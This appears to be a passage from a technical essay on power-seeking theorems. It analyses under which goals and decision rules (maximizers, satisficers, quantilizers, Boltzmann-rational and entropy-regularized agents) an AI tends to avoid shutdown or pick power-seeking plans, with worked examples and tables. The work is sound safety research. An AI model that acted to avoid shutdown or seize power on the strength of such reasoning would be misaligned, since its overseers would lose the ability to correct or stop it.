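The trouble so far arises because only "on" requires an extra step. Suppose "off" requires one too, so that the machine passes through a new state x, perhaps while it saves its files, before it enters d. If we leave out the start and multiply the counts by (1−γ), "off" now has γ(1−γ) on x and γ² on d. Swapping x with h and d with a turns this into "on, then a", so "on" contains a copy of "off" at every discount factor.

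"On" contains only one such copy, however. Turning "off" into "on, then b" would also require swapping x with h, which would disturb the first copy, since both "on" plans pass through h. In the orbit that gives a reward of 1 to a single state, "on" wins if that state is h, a or b, and "off" wins if it is x or d, a ratio of three to two at any γ strictly between 0 and 1. In the farsighted limit, rewards at x and h no longer matter, and the ratio is two to one.

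Giving the machine an extra step before it shuts down also makes shutdown optimal for slightly fewer goals. With independent uniform rewards, "on" is optimal with probability 0.617 at γ = 0.5 and 0.666 at γ = 0.9, compared with 0.583 and 0.65 in the original example.

The general theorem still doesn't apply, because the relabelling has to map the whole menu onto itself. Swapping x with h and d with a turns "on, then b" into a plan the machine doesn't have, one that passes through x and ends in b. The 2021 option-keeping result does cover optimal agents, since the machine can enter either branch only by choosing it at the start. Turner and Tadepalli also prove a lemma for optimal choice that requires this only of the menu that remains after removing the larger side's spare plans, those that belong to no copy. Here the spare plan is "on, then b", and once it is removed, the swaps exchange the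 two remaining plans.

A short argument shows that the majority result still holds for Boltzmann-rational agents and satisficers. Let V be the return of "off" and W the return of "on, then a", both multiplied by (1−γ) and excluding the reward at the start. Swapping the rewards of x and h, and those of d and a, gives "off" the return W and "on, then a" the return V. The return of "on, then b" may change to any value.

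- An optimal agent that strictly prefers "off" has V > W. After the exchange, "on, then a" beats "off", and if "on, then b" does better still, "on" wins anyway.
- A Boltzmann-rational agent gives each plan a weight that grows with its return. If "off" outweighs both "on" plans together, then V > W. After the exchange, "on, then a" alone outweighs "off", and the third plan can only add to the lead.
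- A satisficer favours "off" only if "off" reaches the threshold and neither "on" plan does. After the exchange, "off" misses the threshold and "on, then a" reaches it.

In each case the exchange turns a reward function that favours "off" into one that favours "on", and a second exchange undoes it. Reward functions that favour "off" therefore cannot be in the majority at any discount factor. How γ changes the effect of a fixed threshold or temperature is a separate question.

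The argument works because "on, then b" counts as a way of choosing "on", so no change in its return can help "off". Not every rule based on expected utility has this property. One that lacks it is the rule of picking the plan whose return is farthest from the menu's average. Suppose γ = 0.1 and the rewards 1 to 5 are assigned to the five states other than the start. The two "on" plans share the step in h, which has most of the weight at such a low γ, so their returns are close together and the return of "off" is always farthest from the average. An agent following this rule chooses "off" in all 120 arrangements of the rewards, even though "on" contains a copy of "off" and the rule depends only on expected utilities.

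So the general theorem needs the whole-menu condition or a replacement for it. In this example, it would be enough that adding another "on" plan to the menu never shifts the balance towards "off". Most reasonable rules probably meet this weaker condition.

### Three quarters, in the limit

In an appendix to the 2022 paper, Turner and Tadepalli extend its multiple majorities to optimal policies in Markov decision processes by strengthening the 2021 theorem about long-run patterns. Under the same condition on shared states, a set of patterns that contains n copies of another set has an n-fold majority for containing a pattern with the highest average reward.

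They apply this to the fork from the 2021 paper, which also has a third exit, leading to a terminal state. The agent can stay forever in any of four states: the terminal state, one on the left and two on the right. Swapping the terminal state with each of the other three gives three copies. This raises the share of each orbit guaranteed to favour avoiding the terminal state from one half to three quarters. The true share can be higher, because on the left the agent can also alternate between two states, and for some reward functions this is better than staying in any one state.

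More generally, if an agent can settle in any of k shutdown states or at least nk other states, where n is a whole number, the majority against shutdown is at least n to one. With two shutdown states and three others, direct counting gives three to two, but the theorem guarantees only a ratio of at least one to one. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture a fractional version for general sets of options.

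All of this concerns average reward, the farsighted limit, as does the paper's remark that perhaps only one in a million reward functions makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die at once. A discount factor below 1 can change such figures greatly. If the original shutdown example had a million final states behind "on", still with one step in h, and rewards were drawn uniformly, "off" would be optimal in about one in a million draws in the farsighted limit. At γ = 0.9, it would be optimal in about 5% of draws, because the reward of h still has a tenth of the weight. The discount factor would have to be within about two millionths of 1 to reduce the share to two in a million.

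The paper's claims about agents that are not optimal mostly avoid the question of discounting by ignoring rewards earned along the way. Its Boltzmann-rational and reward-minimizing Pac-Man agents choose among long-run cycles, so those results also concern the limit as γ approaches 1. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the analysis rewards only what the player sees at step 1,000, so discounting multiplies the value of every plan by γ^1000 and leaves their ranking unchanged. The same holds in the shutdown example if the only reward comes at one fixed time after the machine has reached its final state. In that case "on" contains two copies of "off" at every discount factor, and the two-to-one majority is the same for an optimal agent with γ = 0.5 as for one with γ = 0.999.

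## Do satisficers and quantilizers escape the result?

Herbert Simon introduced satisficing in 1955. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, describe it as searching for an alternative that meets an aspiration level, without optimizing. A satisficer takes the first such option it finds. In the encyclopedia entry *Satisficing Behavior*, for example, a shopper sets an aspiration level, looks at products until one reaches it, and buys that one.

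Turner and Tadepalli leave out the search. Their satisficer sees the whole menu C and picks at random, with equal chances, among all plans whose expected utility is at least a threshold t. The chance that it picks a plan from a set X is

(number of plans in X worth at least t) / (number of plans in C worth at least t),

and they set this to 0 if no plan reaches t. Only expected utilities enter the formula, so the general theorem gives satisficers the same guaranteed majorities as maximizers.

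### Four ties out of six

In the Pac-Man case with a threshold of 3, the satisficer strictly favours survival in only two of the six arrangements, and in the four ties Pac-Man dies half the time. The caption to the paper's table says that two-thirds of the arrangements strictly favour survival under each of the four rules it covers, which is wrong for the satisficer. The theorem still holds, because it only requires that at least twice as many arrangements strictly favour survival as strictly favour death, and here none strictly favour death.

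Other thresholds give other votes:

| Threshold | Acceptable outcomes | Favour survival | Favour death | Tied | Average chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | one | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 3 | two | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2/3 |
| 0 | all three | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

The last column is the same in every row. With a threshold of 7, two of the six arrangements make death certain and the other four rule it out. With a threshold of 0, every arrangement carries a one-in-three chance of death. If all six arrangements are equally likely, the satisficer survives exactly as often as a maximizer does, whatever the vote count. Counting votes is a poor measure for an agent that chooses at random, so the four ties don't show that satisficing is safer.

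### A fixed threshold and a changing discount factor

Discounted returns grow as γ approaches 1, so a threshold that is hard to reach at one discount factor can be trivial at another. In the shutdown example, let d, a and b have a reward of 1 and let the start and h have 0. "Off" then has a return of γ/(1−γ) and each "on" plan has γ²/(1−γ). With a threshold of 5:

| γ | Return of "off" | Return of each "on" plan | Acceptable plans | Chance of "on" |
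|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 3.2 | none | 0 |
| 0.85 | 5.67 | 4.82 | "off" only | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 8.1 | all three | 2/3 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 98.01 | all three | 2/3 |

"Off" becomes acceptable at γ = 5/6, about 0.833. The "on" plans become acceptable at about 0.854, where the chance of "on" jumps from 0 to 2/3. A maximizer with these rewards chooses "off" at every γ strictly between 0 and 1, because "on" only delays it by a step.

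The satisficer is therefore more likely than the maximizer to avoid shutdown here, and extra options increase the difference. With a million final states reachable from "on", each with a reward of 1, the satisficer at γ = 0.9 switches off about once in a million runs, while the maximizer still switches off every time.

A threshold of 5 on the return is the same as a threshold of 5(1−γ) on the discounted average reward per step. It is 0.5 at γ = 0.9 but only 0.05 at γ = 0.99. As γ approaches 1 it falls to zero, so every plan with a positive long-run average reward eventually passes. Suppose shutdown is ten times as good as anything else, with r(d) = 1 and r(a) = r(b) = 0.1. At γ = 0.99 the "on" plans still have returns of about 9.8, so all three plans are acceptable and the machine stays on with probability 2/3.

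With a fixed threshold on the return, a farsighted satisficer's choices hardly depend on its goal. If the designers instead set the threshold on the average reward per step, say at 0.5, only "off" meets the threshold for the same machine at γ = 0.99. In the farsighted limit, a plan passes a per-step threshold if its final state's reward is above that threshold. The three final states are then interchangeable again, "on" contains two copies of "off", and the two-to-one guarantee holds.

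At moderate γ, the guarantee can fail for satisficers as it does for maximizers, because the copies are missing. For example, suppose two of the states d, h, a and b have reward 1 and the other two have reward 0, with γ = 0.9 and a threshold of 8.5. "Off" is acceptable whenever d has a 1. An "on" plan needs a 1 in both h and its final state, because a 1 in the final state alone gives only 8.1. Of the six possible arrangements, "off" is acceptable in three, "on" in two, and neither in one.

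### Equal chances among acceptable plans

These results depend mostly on the assumption that the agent chooses uniformly among acceptable plans, which a satisficer need not do. If Simon's agent searches the menu in a random order and takes the first acceptable plan, it does choose uniformly. But people usually start with the easy or familiar options, and a machine could also search in a non-random order.

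A satisficer's behaviour also depends on what it treats as one plan. The theorem counts visit distributions, and the shutdown example has three. A full policy also specifies what the machine would do in h, even if it never gets there, so there are four policies, two starting with "off" and two with "on". If every policy is acceptable, a satisficer that draws uniformly from them stays on with probability 1/2. With ten final states behind "on", there are ten policies of each kind, and the probability is still 1/2. Counting policies instead of visit distributions therefore removes the bias towards "on", although the environment and the threshold are the same.

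Now suppose the machine considers "off" first and takes it whenever it is acceptable. In the Pac-Man version, this rule chooses death in four of the six arrangements with threshold 3, and in all six with threshold 0. It is not retargetable from death to survival in the required sense, because a retargetable rule never chooses death in a majority of arrangements. The theorem about expected utility doesn't cover it, since the choice depends on which plan is "off" as well as on what each plan is worth. Unlike the rule that always sends Pac-Man to the ghost, this one still responds to its goal, because it chooses an acceptable fruit if death falls below the threshold.

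Defaults also matter when no plan is good enough. The paper's formula then gives every option a probability of 0, which the vote treats as a tie, but a real machine still has to do something. If it defaults to the best plan available, it acts as a maximizer in those cases. If it defaults to "off", Pac-Man chooses death under all six arrangements when the threshold is 11.

Some satisficers escape the result, such as one that prefers shutdown whenever shutdown is good enough. But this machine does no work if immediate shutdown is good enough, so its operators will raise the threshold or change the rewards until shutdown no longer passes. The default to shutdown then has no effect, and the machine chooses among the plans that keep it on. The default may become useful again once the work is done, provided that shutdown is then acceptable under the goal. Satisficing doesn't solve the separate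 problem of writing such a goal.

### Quantilizers

A threshold also doesn't limit how drastic an acceptable plan can be. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), repeats a common objection that a satisficer might build a maximizer, since maximizing is a very effective way to reach a threshold. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer partly in response. It starts with a base distribution over actions, which might reflect how likely a person is to take each one. It then ranks the actions by expected utility and draws one from the top fraction q of the base distribution, keeping the relative weights within that fraction. An action that people almost never take, such as handing control to a maximizer, remains unlikely even if it ranks at the top.

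The guarantee follows from the definition. A quantilizer keeps only the top fraction q of the base distribution and rescales it, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If costs are never negative, the expected cost can grow by at most the same factor. Drawing from the top tenth therefore has at most 10 times the expected cost of drawing from the base distribution. According to MIRI, Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same limit on costs does better.

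A quantilizer's cut-off moves with the returns, so γ cannot undermine it as it can a fixed threshold. With the rewards used above, a uniform base distribution over the three plans and q = 1/3, a quantilizer chooses "off" at every γ strictly between 0 and 1, as a maximizer does.

Turner and Tadepalli prove the n-fold majority for quantilizers only when the base distribution is uniform over the menu. Their proof relabels outcomes and requires each plan to have the same base weight as the plan that replaces it, which a uniform base guarantees. They conjecture that the result also holds for any base distribution that gives every plan in B at least as much weight as every plan in A.

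As stated, the conjecture is false, because the weights of other plans on the menu can matter too. Suppose there are three outcomes and four plans:

| Plan | Result | Base weight |
|---|---|---|
| The only plan in A | outcome 1 or 3, with equal chances | 0.2 |
| The only plan in B | outcome 2 or 3, with equal chances | 0.2 |
| Sure thing 1 | outcome 1 | 0.05 |
| Sure thing 2 | outcome 2 | 0.55 |

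Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns A into B and maps the menu onto itself, and the weights of A and B meet the conjecture's condition. Utilities of 10, 9 and 0 can be assigned to the outcomes in six ways. A quantilizer that draws from the top fifth favors A in two of these arrangements, favors B in one, and chooses neither in the other three. When outcome 2 is best, sure thing 2 fills the whole top fifth and excludes B, but sure thing 1 has too little weight to exclude A when outcome 1 is best. The conjecture needs either a further condition on plans outside A and B or a menu without such plans.

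### A base drawn from human behaviour

The quantilizers that safety researchers have in mind don't use a uniform base. Suppose that people in the machine's position would choose "off" 90% of the time and each "on" plan 5% of the time. Even the conjecture doesn't apply to this base. In the farsighted limit, with rewards of 10, 5 and 0 for the three final states, the six arrangements divide as follows:

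| Fraction q | Favour "on" | Favour "off" | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

At q = 0.5, the chance of "on" is at most 0.1/0.5, or 20%, whatever the goal. At q = 0.1 this limit reaches 100%, so it rules nothing out. At q = 0.01 the quantilizer behaves like a maximizer in all six arrangements. A quantilizer can therefore escape the result if its base distribution favours shutdown and it optimizes only mildly. But whether the base distribution favours shutdown depends on the human behaviour it is based on. If it were instead based on how people treat threats to their own lives, nearly all its weight would be on staying alive.

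Turner replies that a single draw from the base distribution being safe isn't enough. Operators who get a dull result will probably run the system again until it does something interesting, so safety depends on how safe the base distribution is among plans that do something interesting. In the q = 0.5 case, when "off" has the lowest reward, each run has a 20% chance of "on". If the operators restart the machine every time it switches itself off, it has an 89% chance of staying on at least once in ten runs.

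Staying on may be harmless, so suppose instead that 90% of human plans achieve nothing notable, 9% are useful and safe, and 1% achieve something notable by seizing power. A single draw is power-seeking one time in a hundred, but if operators redraw until they get a notable plan, the result is power-seeking one time in ten. If they also restrict the draw to the top tenth of the notable plans, Taylor's bound allows a power-seeking plan every time. The objection is strongest for tasks that people rarely or never accomplish, such as curing cancer, because almost all plans in the base distribution then achieve nothing notable. For routine tasks, most draws are already useful, so there is little reason to redraw.

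Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee in a similar way, and MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If the machine draws from the top tenth at every step, a sequence of three actions can be 1,000 times as likely as under the base distribution, and a sequence of ten can be 10 billion times as likely. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this multiplication, but it requires a base distribution over long plans, which is much harder to obtain than one over single actions. In an online discussion hosted by Forethought, a research organisation, one participant says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

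## How do temperature and discounting interact in a Boltzmann-rational agent?

A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses every option with some probability, and better options with higher probability. The temperature T sets how much higher, and the agent needs neither a satisficer's threshold nor a quantilizer's cut-off. The term "Boltzmann-rational" covers two different agents, because the options can be whole plans or single actions.

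Turner and Tadepalli prove their theorem for an agent that draws a whole plan. If G is the return of a plan, then

P(plan) = exp(G/T) / (the sum of exp(G/T) over all plans).

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a paper about inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour, uses the name for an agent that draws one action at a time:

P(action) = exp(Q/T) / (the sum of exp(Q/T) over the actions available in that state).

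Here Q is the optimal action value, the return from taking the action and then acting optimally. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, describes the exponential rule over actions as the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning. So in reinforcement learning, "Boltzmann-rational" usually refers to an agent that the 2022 theorem does not cover.

The action-level agent is slightly inconsistent. In the shutdown example, it values "on" as if it were certain to pick the better of a and b later, but at h it again chooses at random.

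### Two limits at high temperature

As T grows, G/T approaches 0 and every plan's weight approaches 1. Two of the three plans in the shutdown example start with "on", so the plan-level agent's probability of staying on approaches 2/3. For the action-level agent, the weights of "off" and "on" both approach 1, so its probability of staying on approaches 1/2. Neither limit depends on the rewards or the discount factor γ.

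*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) illustrates the same difference with a road map. Three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. A plan-level traveller takes each route a third of the time. An action-level traveller takes the separate route half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time, and its probabilities are different for the return trip from B to A. The paper calls this label bias, a term from work on sequence models, and considers it a flaw in the action-level rule because equally good routes should be equally likely.

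As T approaches 0, both agents become optimal and the difference between them vanishes, unless plans tie for best. *A Theoretical Connection Between Statistical Physics and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows that, close to zero temperature, an agent that weighs whole paths takes one of two equally good actions twice as often as the other if twice as many optimal paths follow it, whereas the usual Boltzmann policy takes both equally often. For example, if d, h, a and b all have the same reward, the plan-level agent stays on with probability 2/3 at every temperature and the action-level agent with probability 1/2.

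### When shutdown is the better choice

With the rewards from the first satisficer example (1 for d, a and b, and 0 for h), the return for "off" is higher by exactly γ, so an optimal agent always switches off.

For the plan-level agent, each "on" plan has exp(−γ/T) times the weight of "off", and there are two of them:

P("on") = 2 / (2 + exp(γ/T)).

This is more than 1/2 once exp(γ/T) is less than 2, that is, once T exceeds γ/ln 2. For the action-level agent,

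P("on") = 1 / (1 + exp(γ/T)),

which is below 1/2 at every temperature.

| γ | Plan-level, T = 1 | Plan-level, T = 2 | Action-level, T = 1 | Action-level, T = 2 | γ/ln 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.548 | 0.609 | 0.378 | 0.438 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.448 | 0.560 | 0.289 | 0.389 | 1.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.426 | 0.549 | 0.271 | 0.379 | 1.43 |

At γ = 0.9 and T = 2, then, the plan-level agent usually avoids shutdown although its goal favours shutdown. Taking logarithms of the odds shows where this comes from. For any rewards, the plan-level agent satisfies

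ln(P("on")/P("off")) = (G_on − G_off)/T + ln N,

where G_on is the return of the best "on" plan and N is an effective number of "on" plans. Each plan counts towards N by its weight relative to the best one, so N lies between 1 and 2 here. The action-level agent has the same formula without ln N. In the example the first term is −γ/T and the second is ln 2, and the second is larger when T exceeds γ/ln 2.

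With more final states, the gap between the two agents becomes very large. Suppose a million final states lie behind "on", each with a reward of 1, with γ = 0.9 and T = 0.1. At this low temperature, "off" has about 8,100 times the weight of any single "on" plan. The action-level agent stays on in about one of every 8,100 runs, while the plan-level agent stays on in 99.2% of runs.

The formula also explains why the action-level agent behaves so much like an optimal one. At any temperature, it is more likely than not to choose "on" exactly when "on" is optimal, so in every orbit the two agents favour "on" in the same arrangements, whatever the discount factor. For a plan-level agent, temperature can change which option most arrangements favour, because the number of plans matters more as temperature rises. In the orbit with rewards 0, 200, 219 and 220, an optimal agent at γ = 0.9 favours "off"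 in 14 of 24 arrangements. A plan-level agent gives the same count at low temperatures, but the arrangements are evenly split above T ≈ 31, most favour "on" above T ≈ 377, and all 24 do above T ≈ 960.

### Raising γ cools the agent

A temperature has no meaning on its own. Pitis points out that multiplying all rewards by some factor and the temperature by the same factor leaves every choice probability as it was, so a claim about the right temperature is empty until someone fixes the scale of the rewards. The discount factor changes this scale as well. If a plan earns an average reward of m per step, its return is m/(1−γ), and its exponent is

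G/T = m / (T(1−γ)).

A Boltzmann-rational agent with temperature T behaves like one that compares average rewards at an effective temperature of T(1−γ). At T = 1, this effective temperature is 0.1 for γ = 0.9 and 0.01 for γ = 0.99. Raising γ while T stays fixed, which makes the agent more farsighted, therefore has the same effect on its comparison of long-run outcomes as lowering T.

The rewards that opened the shutdown example, r(d) = 0.8, r(h) = 0, r(a) = 0.9 and r(b) = 0.2, show how fast this happens. The table gives the plan-level agent's chance of choosing "on", once with T fixed at 1 and once with T raised in step with 1/(1−γ):

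| γ | T = 1 | T = 0.1/(1−γ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.523 | 0.523 |
| 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.711 |
| 0.999 | above 0.9999 | 0.729 |

At a fixed temperature T, an agent that is almost indifferent at γ = 0.9 is nearly optimal at γ = 0.99. State a is better than d by only 0.1 per step, but over a long future this adds up to many times T. The figures for the action-level agent are almost the same because b is so poor that N is barely above 1.

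The cooling effect of raising γ does not separate plans with equal long-run rewards. In the example where "off" leads by γ, the lead never exceeds 1. At T = 1, the plan-level agent's chance of "on" settles at 0.424 as γ approaches 1, so a single step in h still affects its choice even when its horizon is very long. If T instead grows with 1/(1−γ), the lead becomes negligible relative to T and the chance approaches 2/3.

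In general, if T(1−γ) stays fixed at some value τ while γ approaches 1, brief visits drop out and the plan-level agent tends to a Boltzmann choice among d, a and b, based on their rewards alone:

P(d) = exp(r(d)/τ) / (exp(r(d)/τ) + exp(r(a)/τ) + exp(r(b)/τ)).

Here the 2022 theorem applies in full, and "on" has at least a two-to-one majority in every orbit at every τ. Turner and Tadepalli's Boltzmann-rational Pac-Man already chooses among final outcomes in this way, so its temperature of 1 means τ = 1. A discounting agent with γ = 0.99 would need T = 100 to have the same τ.

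### Reward and number

In this limit one can separate what the tendency owes to reward from what it owes to the number of plans. Give d, a and b the rewards 10, 5 and 0 in all six possible ways and average the chance of "on" over the six:

| τ | Plan-level average | Action-level average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.667 | 0.577 |
| 100 | 0.667 | 0.508 |

The plan-level average is 2/3 at every temperature. Each of the three outcomes gets each reward equally often, so all three are equally likely on average, and two of them require staying on. The action-level average is (1 + s)/3, where s = 1/(1 + exp(−10/τ)), and it falls from 2/3 to 1/2 as τ rises.

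The plan-level agent stays on with probability 2/3 at all three temperatures, but the cause changes. At τ = 1, both agents nearly always pursue the best of the three rewards, which requires staying on in four of six cases. Their entire advantage over 1/2 comes from reward, in the sense that they stay on because doing so serves their goal. At τ = 10, reward accounts for a little under half of the plan-level agent's advantage, if the action-level agent's advantage is taken as the measure of reward's contribution. At τ = 100, the goal hardly matters, and the plan-level agent stays on because two of its three possible plans begin with "on".

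The plan-level majority for "on" grows as τ rises. At low τ, four of the six arrangements favour "on". Above τ ≈ 10.4 all six do, because the agent is then more likely to choose one of the two poorer outcomes than even a shutdown worth 10. A larger majority here therefore indicates that reward has less influence on the agent's choices.

In richer environments the number of plans can overwhelm any reward. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9. "Off" can then lead by at most 9. Suppose also that a machine that stays on faces a series of two-way choices, with each combination leading through different states. Thirteen such choices give 8,192 plans, and exp(9) is about 8,103. At T = 1 the plan-level agent therefore stays on more often than not even if shutdown has the highest possible reward and everything else is worth nothing. At γ = 0.99 it takes 143 choices. Discounting limits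 how much reward is at stake in the distant future, but nothing in the plan-level formula discounts the number of distant choices. (An agent that values randomness for its own sake, and discounts it, is a different case again.)

### What would make an agent count plans?

The plan-level agent's behaviour at high temperature thus depends on the list of plans, which depends on how someone describes the environment. In the example where "off" leads by γ, the chance of "on" is 0.448 when γ = 0.9 and T = 1. Splitting b into two states that differ only trivially raises that chance to 0.55, although the machine can do nothing new.

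Pitis discusses the same fault in choices between single options. The exponential rule follows from a set of axioms, with action values that include a bonus for being able to choose, unlike the optimal action values used above. The main axiom is that the relative odds of two options must not depend on which other options are available. This is plausible for unrelated options but fails for near-duplicates. If a language model chooses among eleven equally good answers and ten of them paraphrase each other, the rule gives the paraphrases about 91% of the probability. Pitis leaves open whether the axiom for single choices implies the corresponding axiom for whole trajectories, which a plan-level agent would need.

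The nested logit model, an older remedy from economics, sorts similar options into groups and allows each group its own temperature. If the two "on" plans form a group with inner temperature T′, the ln 2 in the example becomes (T′/T) · ln 2. The result is the plan-level agent when T′ equals T, and it approaches the action-level agent as T′ approaches 0. The two agents are therefore the ends of a range, and we can't tell from the environment where a given machine falls between them.

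The result can also change if the agent chooses among whole policies instead of single actions. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, model a person as drawing a policy, with probability proportional to the exponential of its expected return, and then keeping to it. In their example, a commuter has taken a longer route four days in a row. Their model predicts the longer route on day five, while a model that draws a new path every day still predicts the shortest. A model like theirs needs a base measure, which sets how policies are weighted before their returns are considered. If every probability of choosing "on" is equally likely beforehand, the machine with γ = 0.9 and T = 1 stays on 42.6% of the time. With only the four deterministic policies, it stays on 28.9% of the time, the same as the action-level agent, because two of the four begin with "off". No temperature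 raises either figure above 1/2.

There is some evidence that people choose among whole paths. Ziebart and colleagues fitted a path-level model and an action-level model to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. The most likely route under the path-level model shared 78.8% of its distance with the route actually driven, compared with 77.3% for the action-level model. The path-level model also made the driven routes nearly three times as probable per trip, on a geometric average. But these drivers were going to known destinations, and the researchers fitted the path-level model to a fixed class of reasonably good routes, so the number of absurd detours could not influence the result. The result is therefore weak support for counting every possible future of a machine that stays on.

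The choice between the plan-level and action-level models matters most when a machine has repeated chances to switch itself off. Suppose it can switch off at any of ten successive steps and, if it never does, reaches one of 1,000 final states. At very high temperature, the plan-level agent chooses almost uniformly among 1,010 plans, 1,000 of which avoid shutdown, so it avoids shutdown about 99% of the time. The action-level agent has a roughly even chance of switching off at each step, so it avoids shutdown in only about one run in a thousand.

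A program could implement a plan-level agent by generating complete plans with equal probability, scoring each one, and accepting it with a chance proportional to exp(G/T), starting again after each rejection. We would need separate evidence that the generator gives every plan equal probability. If it builds plans one random action at a time, "off" makes up half of its proposals, and in the example where "off" leads by γ, the program behaves exactly like the action-level agent.

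More generally, one can multiply each plan's exponential weight by a reference probability. Pitis notes that the usual objective for training language models on human feedback has this form for actions, with an earlier version of the model as the reference. For plans, the logarithm of a ratio of reference probabilities then replaces the term ln N, and the number of plans no longer matters by itself. If the reference probability is 90% for "off" and 5% for each "on" plan, the machine with γ = 0.9 stays on 4.3% of the time at T = 1, and no more than 10% of the time at any temperature.

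## Does rewarding randomness make an agent keep its options open?

A Boltzmann-rational agent acts randomly but gains nothing by it. An entropy-regularized policy, the kind that the algorithm soft actor-critic learns, earns a bonus for being random. It maximizes the expected value of

Σ γᵗ · [r(sₜ) + T · H(sₜ)], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

H(s) is the entropy of the agent's choice in state s, −Σ π(a|s) · ln π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability of action a. It is 0 if the agent always takes the same action there, and reaches its maximum, ln k, if the agent chooses equally among k actions. The temperature T is the amount of reward the agent gets per unit of entropy. The discount factor γ applies to both future entropy and future reward.

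### The soft Bellman equation

The best policy of this kind satisfies three equations:

Q(s, a) = r(s) + γ · E[V(s′)]

V(s) = T · ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)/T), summed over the actions available in s

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/T)

Q(s, a) is the reward for the current step plus the discounted value of the next state s′. The value of a state, V(s), is a soft version of the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation. If a state has only one action, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, and V equals Q. If it has k equally good actions, V equals Q + T ln k. If one action is far better than the rest, V is barely above that action's Q. As T approaches 0, V approaches the ordinary optimal value.

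The third equation has the same form as the action-level Boltzmann rule, but its Q includes the bonuses the agent will earn later.

### One choice, one step away

In the shutdown example, let each of the final states d, a and b have a single action, which is to remain there. The agent earns no bonus in these states. State h offers two actions, so as T grows and rewards stop mattering, V(h)/T tends to ln 2 while V(d)/T tends to 0. Both states are one step away from the start, so the odds of "on" tend to exp(γ ln 2), or 2^γ, and

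P("on") → 2^γ / (1 + 2^γ).

| High-temperature limit of P("on") | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-level Boltzmann | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Entropy-regularized | 0.500 | 0.586 | 0.651 | 0.667 |
| Plan-level Boltzmann | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

So the entropy-regularized agent matches the action-level agent at γ = 0 and approaches the plan-level agent as γ approaches 1. In between, it discounts the number of its options, so that n options t steps away count as n to the power γᵗ. With t = 1, a million final states reachable through h count as about 250,000 at γ = 0.9 and as 1,000 at γ = 0.5.

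The middle row almost matches 1/2 + γ/6, the chance that "on" is optimal when rewards are uniformly distributed, but this is a coincidence. The formula averages over goals and assumes the agent pursues each one perfectly, while the middle row describes an agent that ignores its goal.

### Why γ = 1 gives the plan-level rule

Consider a deterministic task in which every path ends after finitely many steps, so that γ can equal 1. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its actions, each of which is exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/T). With γ = 1, Q(s, a) is r(s) + V(s′). Along the path, each later state's value therefore appears once with a plus sign, as the place an action leads to, and once with a minus sign, as the place where the agent chooses next. These terms cancel, which leaves

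P(path) = exp(G/T) / exp(V(start)/T),

where G is the total reward along the path. This is the plan-level Boltzmann rule. With γ below 1, the positive terms are smaller than the negative ones and the cancellation fails.

*A Theoretical Connection Between Statistical Physics and Reinforcement Learning* starts instead from a weighted sum over whole paths and derives the policy from it. At infinite temperature, that policy picks an action in proportion to the number of paths that begin with it. The paper gives longer paths less weight rather than using a discount factor, so the order in which rewards arrive doesn't matter. In the shutdown example, the two "on" paths are each one step longer than "off". If every extra step multiplies a path's weight by c, the odds of staying on are 2c, and the agent leans towards "off" once c is below 1/2. Under discounting the odds are 2^γ, which is never below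 1, so the agent never leans towards "off".

### When shutdown pays better

Now bring back the rewards for which an optimal agent always switches off, r(h) = 0 and r(d) = r(a) = r(b) = 1. The three random agents have these log odds, with probabilities for γ = 0.9 in the last two columns:

| Agent | ln(P("on")/P("off")) | "On" is the likelier choice if | P("on") at T = 1 | P("on") at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
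| Action-level | −γ/T | never | 0.289 | 0.389 |
| Entropy-regularized | γ ln 2 − γ/T | T > 1/ln 2, about 1.44 | 0.431 | 0.543 |
| Plan-level | ln 2 − γ/T | T > γ/ln 2 | 0.448 | 0.560 |

The threshold for the entropy-regularized agent is the same at every positive γ. By going through h instead of straight to d, the agent gives up a reward of 1 and gains a bonus of T ln 2 in the same step, so γ multiplies both. Making the agent less farsighted therefore brings the probabilities of the two routes closer to even but doesn't change which is more likely.

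### Choices that never end

The shutdown example gives the machine only one more choice after it stays on. Suppose instead that a machine that stays on has k actions at every step for ever, while a machine that is off still has one. If all rewards are equal, staying on is worth an extra T ln k per step, or T ln k/(1−γ) in total. The agent discounts this once more, because it begins a step later, and divides it by T. The odds of "on" are therefore

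k^(γ/(1−γ)).

| γ | k = 2 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 512 | about 390 million |
| 0.99 | about 6 × 10²⁹ | about 3 × 10⁹⁴ |

The formula does not depend on T, so an agent with a tiny bonus for randomness avoids shutdown as reliably as one with a huge bonus, as long as nothing else distinguishes the two branches. The agent becomes indifferent only when T is exactly 0. If the branches' rewards differ, the odds approach the same value as T grows large.

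To see how the bonus competes with reward, let every step spent off pay 1 and every step spent on pay 0. The log odds of "on" are then (γ/(1−γ)) · (ln k − 1/T), and with k = 2 the chance of "on" is:

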